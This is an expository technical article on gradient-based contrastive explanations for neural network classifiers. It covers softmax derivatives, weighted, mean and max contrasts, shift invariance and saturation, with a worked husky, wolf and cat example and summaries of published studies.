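# Gradient-based contrastive explanations for neural network classifiers

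## What it means to explain one class rather than another

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. A contrastive explanation of its output identifies the features of an input that put one class ahead of another, such as whatever in a photograph led the network to label it a husky rather than a wolf. Gradient-based contrastive methods find these features by using derivatives to measure how each competing class's score responds to small changes in the input or in the network's internal activations, then comparing the responses. Standard gradient methods measure the response of only one class's score.

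That omission can matter a good deal. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes a photograph of a black-footed albatross that a network misclassified as a northern fulmar, a similar seabird, assigning a probability of 0.731 to fulmar and only 0.221 to albatross. Wang and Wang applied Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients to compute a heat map over the image for any chosen class. Positive values mark regions that count towards the class, and negative values mark regions that count against it. They blurred every pixel with a negative value for albatross. If the map had correctly identified the evidence against albatross, blurring those pixels should have raised the albatross probability, or at least not lowered it by much. Instead, it fell to 0.013. When they repeated the test with a contrastive version of the same map, it rose to 0.835.

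| Map that selected the pixels to blur | Albatross | Fulmar |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 0.221 | 0.731 |
| Grad-CAM for albatross | 0.013 | 0.953 |
| Grad-CAM for fulmar | 0.041 | 0.952 |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM for albatross | 0.835 | 0.002 |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM for fulmar | 0.002 | 0.962 |

The two plain Grad-CAM rows are nearly identical. Both maps highlight the bird because both class scores depend on it. Blurring the rest of the picture therefore favors fulmar, whichever class the map was meant to explain. Neither map separates the features the two species share from those that distinguish them.

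This photograph is more dramatic than most. Wang and Wang also ran the test on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, using the images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. They measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the second class raised its average share from 0.290 to 0.406, so plain Grad-CAM usually helps a little. Using the contrastive map instead raised the share to 0.776. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reproduced the numbers more closely than the heat maps. They trained their own network and obtained 0.461 with plain Grad-CAM and 0.759 with the contrastive map, from a starting point of 0.288. They could not make their heat maps look like the published ones, probably because the original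 paper does not describe how they were drawn.

### Scores, probabilities and gradients

For each input x the network computes one raw score per class. The score y_k of class k is its logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a final function, softmax, converts the K logits into K probabilities that are positive and sum to 1:

p_k = exp(y_k) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_K))

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and therefore the highest probability. The target class is the one whose score is to be explained. It is usually the predicted class, but either can differ from the true class, which is the one given by the correct label. In the seabird photograph, the true class is albatross and the predicted class is fulmar, and Wang and Wang took each in turn as the target.

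A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each input feature. The logit gradient of class k gives the rate at which the logit y_k changes as each feature changes and the others stay fixed. If the entry for a feature is 2, raising that feature by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. In a deep network, this local sensitivity holds only near the given input, and a large change to the feature may have a quite different effect. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. Differentiating the probability p_k in the same way gives the probability gradient, which differs from the logit gradient because softmax makes each probability depend on every logit.

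An attribution map assigns a signed number to each input feature or image region, and people often view it as a heat map. The simplest attribution map is the gradient. Another common choice multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, so a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit, even if the score is sensitive to it.

### A classifier with three classes

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows where single-class attribution goes wrong. Its classes are husky, wolf and cat, and its features are body (the build of a dog or wolf), blue eyes, and snow in the background. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, which all equal 1 in the example input.

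| Class | Weight on body | Weight on blue eyes | Weight on snow | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.592 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.359 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.049 |

The probabilities follow from the exponentials of the logits, which are 20.09, 12.18 and 1.65 and add up to 33.92. The classifier predicts husky.

The model is linear, so the gradient of each class's logit is that class's row of weights. Every feature equals 1, so multiplying the gradient by the feature values leaves it unchanged. The attribution map for the husky logit is therefore (2, 1, 0). Its entries add up to the logit of 3, and the body feature accounts for two thirds of that total.

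This correctly explains why the husky logit is high, but it is a poor explanation of why the classifier chose husky over wolf, because body adds the same 2 points to both logits. If the body feature drops to 0, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and husky is still 1.65 times as probable as wolf. Subtracting the wolf row from the husky row gives (0, 1, −0.5), which adds up to husky's lead of 0.5. Blue eyes put husky 1 point ahead, and snow cuts that lead in half. The husky map cannot show this effect of snow, because snow has no weight in the husky logit.

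Husky minus cat gives (2, 0.5, 0), so body supplies 2 of the 2.5 points that separate those two classes, although it contributes nothing against the other competitor. A feature's importance for the same input therefore depends on which competing class is chosen.

Wang and Wang point out that a deep classifier typically ends in a linear layer like the toy model. The earlier layers compute features that all the classes share, and only the last layer has separate weights for each class. An explanation that starts from one logit uses one row of those weights and ignores the rest, which is 199 rows in a network with 200 classes.

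### Fact and foil

The idea that a good explanation depends on the alternative comes from philosophy. Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, worked from the view that to explain a phenomenon is to give its cause. But any event has many causes, and only some are worth mentioning to a given person. Lipton called the event that occurred the fact, and the alternative that someone compares it with, which did not occur, the foil. His later paper *Making a Difference* has an example similar to the husky, in which Johnson wins a race at high altitude. If Johnson does especially well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams is also an altitude specialist.

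For a classifier, the fact is the target class, and the foil is the competing class that the explanation contrasts with it. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) treats every class other than the model's decision as a possible foil and considers each separately.

Contrastive attribution does not fit Lipton's account perfectly. Lipton looks for a cause that was present where the effect occurred and had no counterpart where it did not, and he concedes that this works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. A classifier instead gives several scores for one photograph. The animal's blue eyes are present whether the score is for husky or wolf, but the two logits weight them differently. Contrastive attribution can therefore borrow the form of Lipton's question, but it needs its own definition of a difference.

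Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. They tend to ask when something surprises them, and the foil is then the outcome they expected. A contrastive answer is also shorter, because it can omit everything that the fact and foil have in common. In Miller's example, a program that classifies arthropods can explain why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle by saying that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. The explainer can also learn from the choice of foil which part of the model the person does not understand.

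Miller's survey also cites a dissenting view from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil. In their view, people ask these questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and the proper answer is an unbroken causal story. If they are right, a single-class map is still useful for answering such questions. A more practical difficulty is that people who ask "Why husky?" seldom name the alternative they have in mind. Someone has to choose a specific foil for them, because, as Miller notes following Lipton, answering "why husky rather than anything else?" requires giving all the causes, which the contrast was meant to avoid.

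Miller also complains that many systems answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations, leaving the reader to find the difference. Showing two Grad-CAM maps side by side, one for albatross and one for fulmar, has this problem. Miller's evidence is about how people explain events to one another. It is a good reason to ask a classifier contrastive questions, but it doesn't show whether people can use a heat map made by subtraction as an answer.

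### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive attribution is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes explaining why the model predicts the target instead of the foil, which is contrastive, from explaining how to modify the input so that the model is more likely to predict the foil, which is counterfactual. A contrastive explanation therefore concerns features already in the input.

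The three-class example shows that contrastive attributions and counterfactuals can give different answers. The contrastive attribution for husky against wolf is (0, 1, −0.5) for the unchanged input. If each feature can only be on or off, the counterfactual is to switch off the blue eyes, which is the smallest change that produces wolf. The logits become 2, 2.5 and 0, and husky and wolf exactly exchange probabilities. Snow plays no part in the counterfactual because it is already on, and switching it off would only widen husky's lead. Yet snow is the one feature in the picture that favours wolf over husky, so its contrastive attribution is negative. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which uses formal logic, finds more generally that the minimal reasons for a classification are not always the same as the minimal changes that would produce another.

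Gradient methods give contrastive explanations rather than counterfactual ones. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) presents it as an advantage that its gradient method needs no changes to the input image, whereas counterfactual methods must find or construct a second image. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the input, although the method doesn't require continuing those changes until the prediction flips. A contrastive explanation can also be used to produce a counterfactual one. The blurred photograph that Wang and Wang's network labelled albatross with a probability of 0.835 is a crude counterfactual that they made from a contrastive map.

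*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) compares both kinds with the ordinary single-class explanation, using a picture of a bullmastiff and a cat. The explanation for "Why bullmastiff?" highlights the dog's face. The explanation for "What if the bullmastiff were not there?" highlights the cat, on which the network would then have based its decision. The explanation for "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" highlights the heavy jowls and the cat. The paper's counterfactual removes the evidence for the prediction without aiming at a particular foil, which is a looser use of "counterfactual" than the one above.

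Usage varies much more than that, and a search for "contrastive explanation" will find work on both questions. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, deliberately uses "contrastive" for what most of the field calls counterfactual. According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), in research that derives explanations by logical proof, contrastive explanations also concern changes of prediction, but only counterfactual ones guarantee the change. Miller reserves "counterfactual" for the hypothetical absence of a cause and uses "foil" for the outcome that did not happen.

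Part of the confusion may come from classifiers with only two classes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) observes that the two kinds of explanation are distinct when there are several classes but hard to tell apart when there are two. With two classes, whatever lowers the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount, so evidence against the first is evidence for the second. With three classes, this no longer has to hold. In the example, switching off body lowers husky from 0.592 to 0.452, but wolf also falls, from 0.359 to 0.274, and all of the lost probability goes to cat.

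## What softmax imposes on the gradients of class probabilities

Switching off the body feature in the three-class example moves probability from husky and wolf to cat, although cat's logit stays at 0.5. Cat's probability rises because the husky and wolf terms in the softmax denominator shrink. Differentiating softmax shows how a class's probability, and therefore its gradient, depends on the competing logits.

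### The derivative of softmax

Let S be the sum exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_K), so that p_i = exp(y_i) / S. Raising y_i increases both the numerator and S, and the quotient rule gives

∂p_i/∂y_i = exp(y_i)/S − exp(y_i)²/S² = p_i(1 − p_i)

Raising the logit of a different class j leaves the numerator alone and increases only S, so p_i falls:

∂p_i/∂y_j = −exp(y_i) exp(y_j)/S² = −p_i p_j

One formula covers both cases if δ_ij stands for 1 when i and j are the same class and 0 when they are not:

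∂p_i/∂y_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j)

The K × K table of these derivatives is the softmax Jacobian. For the husky picture it looks like this:

| Effect on the probability of | Raising the husky logit | Raising the wolf logit | Raising the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.2415 | −0.2127 | −0.0288 |
| Wolf | −0.2127 | 0.2302 | −0.0175 |
| Cat | −0.0288 | −0.0175 | 0.0462 |

If the wolf logit rises by 0.1, the probability of wolf rises by about 0.023. About 0.021 of that comes from husky and only 0.002 from cat, because each of the other classes loses probability in proportion to what it already has.

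The input affects p_t only through the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of p_t is therefore the sum of all the logit gradients, each multiplied by its entry in row t of the Jacobian:

∇p_t = p_t(∇y_t − Σ p_s∇y_s), with s running over all classes, including t

The sum is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by class probability. Increasing a feature therefore raises the probability of the target class only if it raises the target's logit faster than this average. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) draw the same conclusion in *ECSEL* for a classifier whose logits are explicit equations, and describe it as competition between classes.

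In *Grad-CAM++*, an extension of the heat-map method Grad-CAM, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) derived the formula for class scores that are softmax probabilities. For simplicity, however, they used the exponential of a single logit as their score. Its gradient, exp(y_t)∇y_t, is the logit gradient multiplied by exp(y_t), so it again leaves out the competing classes.

In the example, the probability-weighted average of the three logit gradients is (1.903, 0.617, 0.180). Subtracting it from the husky gradient (2, 1, 0) leaves (0.097, 0.383, −0.180), and multiplying by husky's probability of 0.592 gives the first row of this table:

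| Probability gradient | Body | Blue eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.0576 | 0.2271 | −0.1064 |
| Wolf | 0.0349 | −0.2214 | 0.1151 |
| Cat | −0.0925 | −0.0057 | −0.0087 |

Body has the largest entry in the husky logit gradient and the smallest in the husky probability gradient. Snow has no weight in the husky logit, but it lowers the husky probability because it raises the wolf logit. Raising snow from 1 to 1.1 lowers the husky probability from 0.5922 to 0.5815, a fall of 0.0107, and the gradient predicts 0.0106.

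The gradient's prediction is accurate only for small changes. Reducing body from 1 to 0 lowers the husky probability by 0.140, more than twice the predicted 0.058.

### Separating the target from its competitors

The average in the formula includes the target class, which makes the contrast harder to see. The target contributes p_t∇y_t to the average, and subtracting this from ∇y_t leaves (1 − p_t)∇y_t. The other classes have a total probability of 1 − p_t. Let α_s be the share of that total that belongs to class s:

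α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t) = exp(y_s) / (the sum of exp(y_k) over all classes k other than t)

These shares are what softmax would give if the target class did not exist, and they add up to 1. Replacing each p_s with (1 − p_t)α_s and taking out the common factor gives

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)(∇y_t − Σ α_s∇y_s), with s running over the other classes only

The expression in the last bracket is the weighted contrast, which is the target's logit gradient minus an average of the foils' logit gradients that gives more weight to foils with higher probabilities. Wang and Wang proposed this contrast and proved that it is equivalent to explaining the probability. The equivalence means that one backward pass from p_t is enough to compute the contrast, even for a network with 200 classes, because that pass combines all the logit gradients with the right weights.

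For husky, the shares are 0.881 for wolf and 0.119 for cat. The weighted contrast is (0.238, 0.940, −0.440), which is close to husky minus wolf, (0, 1, −0.5). The main difference is the positive entry for body, which comes entirely from cat's small share of the average. Multiplying the contrast by 0.592 × 0.408 = 0.2415 gives the husky row of the table.

The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is positive and the same for every feature, so it scales the map without changing the sign of any entry or the ranking of the features. The sign and ranking depend only on the bracketed term.

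### Why the gradients sum to zero

The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1 for every input. The number 1 has a derivative of zero, so

∇p_1 + ∇p_2 + … + ∇p_K = 0

This holds separately for each feature, so every column in the table of probability gradients adds up to zero. For body, 0.0576 + 0.0349 − 0.0925 = 0. Logit gradients need not add up to zero, and the body weights of 2, 2 and 0 add up to 4.

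A feature can therefore raise the logits of all classes at once, but not all their probabilities. If it raises every logit at the same rate, it has no effect on any probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use this case to show how much logit maps and probability maps can differ. Suppose that one feature raises every logit at rate K_1 and another does so at rate K_2. Both features are irrelevant to the classification, and both have probability gradients of zero, but a logit map ranks the feature with the larger rate higher.

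Because the K probability gradients sum to zero, each is the negative of the sum of the others, so at most K − 1 of them are linearly independent. There can be fewer, for instance when the input has fewer than K − 1 features, but going from logits to probabilities through softmax reduces the number of independent gradients by at most one. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that the softmax Jacobian has rank K − 1. The only direction softmax loses is the one in which all the logits change by the same amount.

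### Two classes, and almost two

With only two classes, the target t and the foil f, the foil's share α_f is 1 and 1 − p_t equals p_f. The formula becomes

∇p_t = p_t p_f(∇y_t − ∇y_f) and ∇p_f = p_t p_f(∇y_f − ∇y_t)

With only two classes, the foil's map is the exact negative of the target's. If we remove cat from the example, husky has a probability of 0.622 and a probability gradient of (0, 0.235, −0.118), while the wolf gradient is (0, −0.235, 0.118). Body no longer has any effect, because cat was the only class that lacked it.

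Wang and Wang use the two-class case to argue that single-logit explanations are inconsistent. A two-class network can have two logits and softmax, or one logit y and the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−y)). Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(y_1) gives p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−(y_1 − y_2))), so the difference between the two logits corresponds to the single logit y. Wang and Wang also prove that the two designs are equivalent under gradient descent. An explanation of the sigmoid network's only logit is therefore already contrastive. The same method applied to one logit of the softmax network gives only half of the comparison, even if the two networks classify every input identically.

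With more classes, the mirror is no longer exact. Rearranging the zero-sum rule gives

∇p_f = −∇p_t − (the sum of the probability gradients of all the remaining classes)

The foil's gradient is the negative of the target's, minus the sum of the other classes' gradients. Each gradient in that sum has a factor of p_s(1 − p_s), which is smaller than p_s, so the sum is usually small when the target and the foil have nearly all the probability between them.

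The albatross photograph comes close to this. The network gave albatross and fulmar a combined probability of 0.952, leaving 0.048 for the other 198 species. The zero-sum rule also holds for Contrastive Grad-CAM if it starts from the probabilities and keeps negative values, because it combines the gradients linearly. Wang and Wang noticed that their contrastive maps for the top two classes looked complementary and attributed this to those classes dominating the prediction. The pixels that one map marks as negative are mostly those that the other marks as positive, so the two contrastive rows in the blurring experiment tested nearly the same division of the picture and are not independent successes.

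The near-mirror relation holds for the map as a whole but may fail for a particular feature. In the three-class example, husky and wolf have a combined probability of 0.951, almost the same as the two seabirds. An exact mirror would give wolf a gradient of (−0.0576, −0.2271, 0.1064), but the actual gradient is (0.0349, −0.2214, 0.1151). The entries for blue eyes and snow are close, but the entry for body has the opposite sign. Body does not separate husky from wolf, so it affects both probabilities only by separating them from cat. An unlikely class can therefore determine the sign of the gradient for a feature that the two leading classes share.

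### Saturation

The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is largest when p_t is 0.5, where it equals 1/4. It falls to 0.09 when p_t is 0.9 and to 0.0099 when p_t is 0.99, and it approaches zero as p_t approaches either 0 or 1. This shrinking, known as saturation, makes the probability gradient tiny for both very likely and very unlikely classes.

The log-odds of the target class, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), can be any real number, and their gradient is the weighted contrast without the factor p_t(1 − p_t). That factor is the slope of the curve of probability against log-odds, which is S-shaped, steepest in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

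Suppose that a constant of 9 is added to the husky logit in the example, taking it from 3 to 12. The husky probability rises to 0.999915, and p_t(1 − p_t) falls from 0.2415 to 0.000085. The probability gradient shrinks to about 1/2,800 of its former size:

| | Body | Blue eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0576 | 0.2271 | −0.1064 |
| After | 0.0000203 | 0.0000799 | −0.0000374 |

Its direction does not change, because the ratios between its entries stay the same. The constant has no derivative, so every logit gradient is unchanged, and the shares of wolf and cat depend only on the wolf and cat logits. Dividing each row by its largest entry would produce identical heat maps.

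The directions of the other classes' gradients do change. Husky's share among wolf's competitors rises from 0.924 to 0.99999, so the wolf gradient now points almost exactly along wolf minus husky, (0, −1, 0.5), and its entry for body falls almost to zero. As one class becomes more dominant, the maps for all the other classes get closer to comparisons with that class alone.

A tiny gradient is accurate here. When the husky probability is 0.9999, changing the snow, whether slightly or a lot, makes almost no difference to it, and even switching off the blue eyes leaves it at 0.9998. But someone who asks why the husky probability is so high usually wants to know what separates the classes, and the size of the probability gradient is misleading about that. The gradient of the logit difference between husky and wolf is (0, 1, −0.5) both before and after the change.

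Saturation shrinks all the gradients in a single map together, but it causes practical trouble when maps from different images are combined. An average over many images gives most of the weight to the uncertain ones. If a dataset contained both versions of the example, the uncertain version would count about 2,800 times as much as the confident one. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of the training loss also approaches zero for confident predictions, so noise left over from training can easily swamp it. This loss is −log p_t, where t is the true class, and its gradient is −∇p_t/p_t. In the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, a probability also rounds to exactly 1 once the target's logit leads by about 17, and the computed gradient may then have the wrong direction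 as well as the wrong size.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, except for methods they consider prone to saturation, including Grad-CAM. They recommend probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path of inputs, since such a path usually passes through less confident predictions. Using logits for the exceptions avoids the small gradients but gives up the comparison between classes, and logits also have a defect of their own.

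### Shift invariance

Softmax is shift-invariant. Adding the same amount g to every logit does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(g). Only such shifts leave the probabilities unchanged. The log of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so two sets of logits that give the same probabilities must have the same pairwise differences, and can differ only by a common amount.

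The common amount does not have to be the same for every input. It can be any function g(x), as long as each class receives the same value for a given x. Every logit gradient then changes from ∇y_k to ∇y_k + ∇g, while two other quantities stay exactly as they were:

- The gradient of the logit difference is (∇y_t + ∇g) − (∇y_f + ∇g), and ∇g cancels.
- The probability gradient subtracts an average of the logit gradients from the target's. The weights in the average add up to 1, so the average also rises by ∇g, which cancels again.

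The second argument works for any contrast whose foil weights add up to 1. This includes the mean contrast, which subtracts the unweighted average over the other classes, and the max contrast, which subtracts the highest-scoring other class.

Adding 3 times the snow feature to each logit in the example changes the husky weights to (2, 1, 3), the wolf weights to (2, 0, 3.5) and the cat weights to (0, 0.5, 3). The new classifier gives the same three probabilities as the old one for every input. But snow is now the strongest evidence for husky in the husky logit map, even though more snow makes husky less likely. Subtracting 3 times the body feature from each logit instead gives husky weights of (−1, 1, 0), so body appears to count against husky. In both versions, the husky weights minus the wolf weights are still (0, 1, −0.5).

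Wang and Wang make this argument for a linear model. Adding δ to the weight on feature i in every class changes that feature's attribution by δx_i for any target class, but changes neither the predictions nor how the classifier reaches them. They conclude that a single-class attribution does not properly explain a classification, even for a linear model.

Srinivas and Fleuret had already made the argument for any network and any function g. Their proof uses the loss for class t, −y_t + log(exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_K)). Adding g to all the logits lowers the first term by g and raises the second by g, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, which can be anything, so a logit map can look like anything without any change in the classifier's probabilities. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless and advise practitioners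 to avoid explanations that use them.

It helps to split the logit gradient into two parts:

∇y_t = ∇log p_t + Σ p_s∇y_s, with s running over all classes

The first part is the gradient of the log-probability. The second part is the same for every class, and adding the same shift to every class's logit gradient changes only this part. For husky, the logit gradient (2, 1, 0) splits into (0.097, 0.383, −0.180) and (1.903, 0.617, 0.180). About 95% of the weight on body comes from the second part, which doesn't affect which class has the highest probability.

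#### Whether it matters in real networks

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out the manipulation on VGG19, a widely used image classifier. They summed the activations at the top left corner of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network has the same output probabilities as the original, but Grad-CAM maps computed from its logits highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The maps computed from the probabilities did not change. They showed only a few pictures, but the result for the probability maps follows from the algebra. Further training would not repair the altered network, because the loss does not depend on the added term and so provides no gradient to correct it.

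A smaller change is enough if it targets the right weights. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) consider networks whose last layer gives each class a weight for each channel, a grid of activations that responds to one kind of visual pattern. Adding δ to one channel's weight for every class brightens each class's heat map wherever that channel is active, and subtracting a large enough δ turns positive evidence into negative. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) similarly prove that any pattern can be added to a related kind of heat map if the same pattern is added for every class.

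Oh and Noh train a second output layer beside the original network, with a separate sigmoid for each class's yes-or-no decision. This resolves the ambiguity without a contrast, because each sigmoid's output changes when its logit shifts. But the original network still makes the predictions, so the heat map describes a layer that did not make them.

All these demonstrations deliberately alter a network. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients, but they do not show this. There is reason to doubt that large shifts arise in the last layer during ordinary training. The derivative of the loss with respect to y_k is p_k − 1 for the true class and p_k for every other class, so the derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights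 therefore also sum to zero over the classes, which keeps the sum of the classes' weights on each feature at its initial value. That value is normally small, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls the sum towards zero.

If those sums and the corresponding sum of the constant terms are exactly zero, the logits add up to zero for every input. The probabilities then determine the logits, which rules out an arbitrary g. This weakens the claim that logit gradients are meaningless in a network trained in the usual way, but it does not make them a good explanation of why one class beat another, because the logits are fixed relative to the plain average of all the classes. In a network for 200 bird species, whatever distinguishes seabirds from the rest can still dominate the maps for both albatross and fulmar.

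Srinivas and Fleuret have a different account of why logit gradients usually look sensible. They proposed that the gradients look meaningful when the classifier's implicit model of images happens to resemble the real distribution of images. The logits define such a model if exp(y_k) is taken to be proportional to the joint probability of an image and class k. Adding g(x) to every logit then changes how likely the image is overall, but not which class fits it best. On this view, a logit gradient shows what would make the picture a more typical husky, which need not be what makes it a husky rather than a wolf.

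They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network with an extra objective that pushed its implicit model towards the data, another with an objective that pushed it away, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's logit gradients ranked as least important and measured how much its accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least for the network trained to match the data and the one with the gradient penalty, and most for the one trained to mismatch the data. Surprisingly, the gradients of the two best networks were also better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels were unimportant to that network.

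This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a logit gradient mainly describes the network it comes from, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation. An independent classifier recognised 80% of the images generated from the network trained with a gradient penalty, which did not aim to match the data, and 73% of those from the network trained to match it. Smoother gradients might account for much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce an implicit model that resembles the data.

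Probability gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change each entry of its gradient by as much as mε. With ε at 0.001 and m at 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 1. Shift invariance protects a contrastive gradient only from changes that all the classes share. If the network's probabilities themselves fluctuate over tiny distances, the gradient at a single point describes those fluctuations.

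## Choosing the competing classes and the output to differentiate

Shift invariance is a reason not to explain a single logit, but it does not determine what to explain instead. One prediction has many shift-invariant contrasts, which can give conflicting attributions for the same feature. Computing a contrastive explanation requires choosing an output to differentiate, and that output determines the competing classes, or foils.

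### The foils behind each output

Let F be any set of classes. The log of the ratio between the target's probability and the total probability of F is

log(p_t / Σ p_s) = y_t − log Σ exp(y_s), with s running over F

The softmax denominator appears in both probabilities and cancels. Differentiating the right-hand side gives the target's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the logit gradients in F. The weights are the probabilities that softmax would assign if the classes in F were the only ones.

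Different choices of F produce the usual outputs:

- If F contains one foil f, its weight is 1 and the output is the logit difference, y_t − y_f.
- If F contains every class except the target, the ratio is p_t/(1 − p_t) and the output is the log-odds. The weights are the shares α_s, so the gradient of the log-odds is exactly the weighted contrast.
- If F contains every class including the target, the total is 1 and the output is the log-probability, log p_t. The target then counts as one of its own foils, which leaves the weighted contrast multiplied by 1 − p_t.

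Differentiating the probability itself adds a further factor of p_t. A single logit has no foils at all.

| Output | Foils | Gradient | Husky gradient (body, blue eyes, snow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | ∇y_t | (2, 1, 0) |
| Probability | All other classes, by share | p_t(1 − p_t) × weighted contrast | (0.058, 0.227, −0.106) |
| Log-probability | All other classes, by share | (1 − p_t) × weighted contrast | (0.097, 0.383, −0.180) |
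| Log-odds | All other classes, by share | Weighted contrast | (0.238, 0.940, −0.440) |
| Logit difference from wolf | Wolf | ∇y_t − ∇y_f | (0, 1, −0.5) |

The gradients of the probability, log-probability and log-odds differ only by a positive scale factor, so they produce the same heat map after rescaling. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities with Grad-CAM and saw almost no difference from ordinary probabilities, as expected. They did see a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that combines gradients from a sequence of inputs, because the scale factor changes from one input to the next and so affects how much each input counts.

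The factor can also make a map disappear. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows a photograph of an axolotl that the image classifier ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it started from the logit but not when it started from the probability. Cai proposes differentiating the sum of the logit and the log-probability, y_t + log p_t. For husky, this gives (2.097, 1.383, −0.180), with body again the largest entry. As the prediction becomes more confident, the log-probability's gradient vanishes, leaving only the logit gradient and its sensitivity to shared shifts.

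The log-odds avoid both the vanishing factor and the logit's problems. They have a weakness when a prediction is as confident as the axolotl one, where the foils have a combined probability below 10⁻¹⁵. The weights then depend on distinctions among classes to which the network assigns almost no probability.

### Mean, weighted and max contrast

Wang and Wang compare the weighted contrast with the mean contrast, which weights all foils equally, and the max contrast, which uses only the top one. For the husky picture, the three give quite different accounts of body:

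| Explanation of husky | Body | Blue eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, no contrast | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.238 | 0.940 | −0.440 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

Body is still the most important feature in the mean contrast, because cat has the same weight as wolf even though its probability is only 0.049. The max contrast excludes cat and assigns no importance to body.

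All three contrasts can be obtained by weighting each foil in proportion to exp(βy_s). Setting β to 0 gives the mean contrast, setting it to 1 gives the weighted contrast, and letting it grow without limit gives the max contrast. The weighted contrast therefore depends on how confident the network is. Doubling every logit in the example would leave all the predicted classes unchanged, but wolf's share of the foils' total weight would rise from 0.881 to 0.982.

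Wang and Wang tested the alternatives on their network for 200 bird species and found that the mean contrast barely changed the Grad-CAM map. They attribute this to the averaging, because positive values for some foils in a region partly cancel negative values for others, and dividing by 199 shrinks what is left.

The way networks train suggests a more exact reason. Subtracting the average of the other logits from the target's logit gives K/(K − 1) times the result of subtracting the average of all K logits. Ordinary training tends to keep the sum of the logits close to zero. If the sum is exactly zero for every input, the mean contrast for K = 200 classes is the logit gradient multiplied by 200/199. The two look different in the husky example only because the weights there do not add up to zero.

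The max contrast fails differently. The two leading classes are each other's highest-scoring competitor, so their maps are exact negatives and the second adds nothing to the first. Neither map includes any information about the third class. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the network gave a probability of 0.484 to groove-billed ani and 0.182 to shiny cowbird, which ranked third. The bird's head counted towards both classes, but more towards cowbird. The max contrast for ani did not show this, but the weighted contrast did, because cowbird had 35% of the foil weight.

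The max contrast can also jump when the runner-up changes. If the body feature in the husky example drops to 0, wolf and cat tie at 0.5. A tiny change in either logit then determines whether the max contrast is (0, 1, −0.5) or (2, 0.5, 0). The weighted contrast gives each foil half the weight at the tie and changes smoothly through it.

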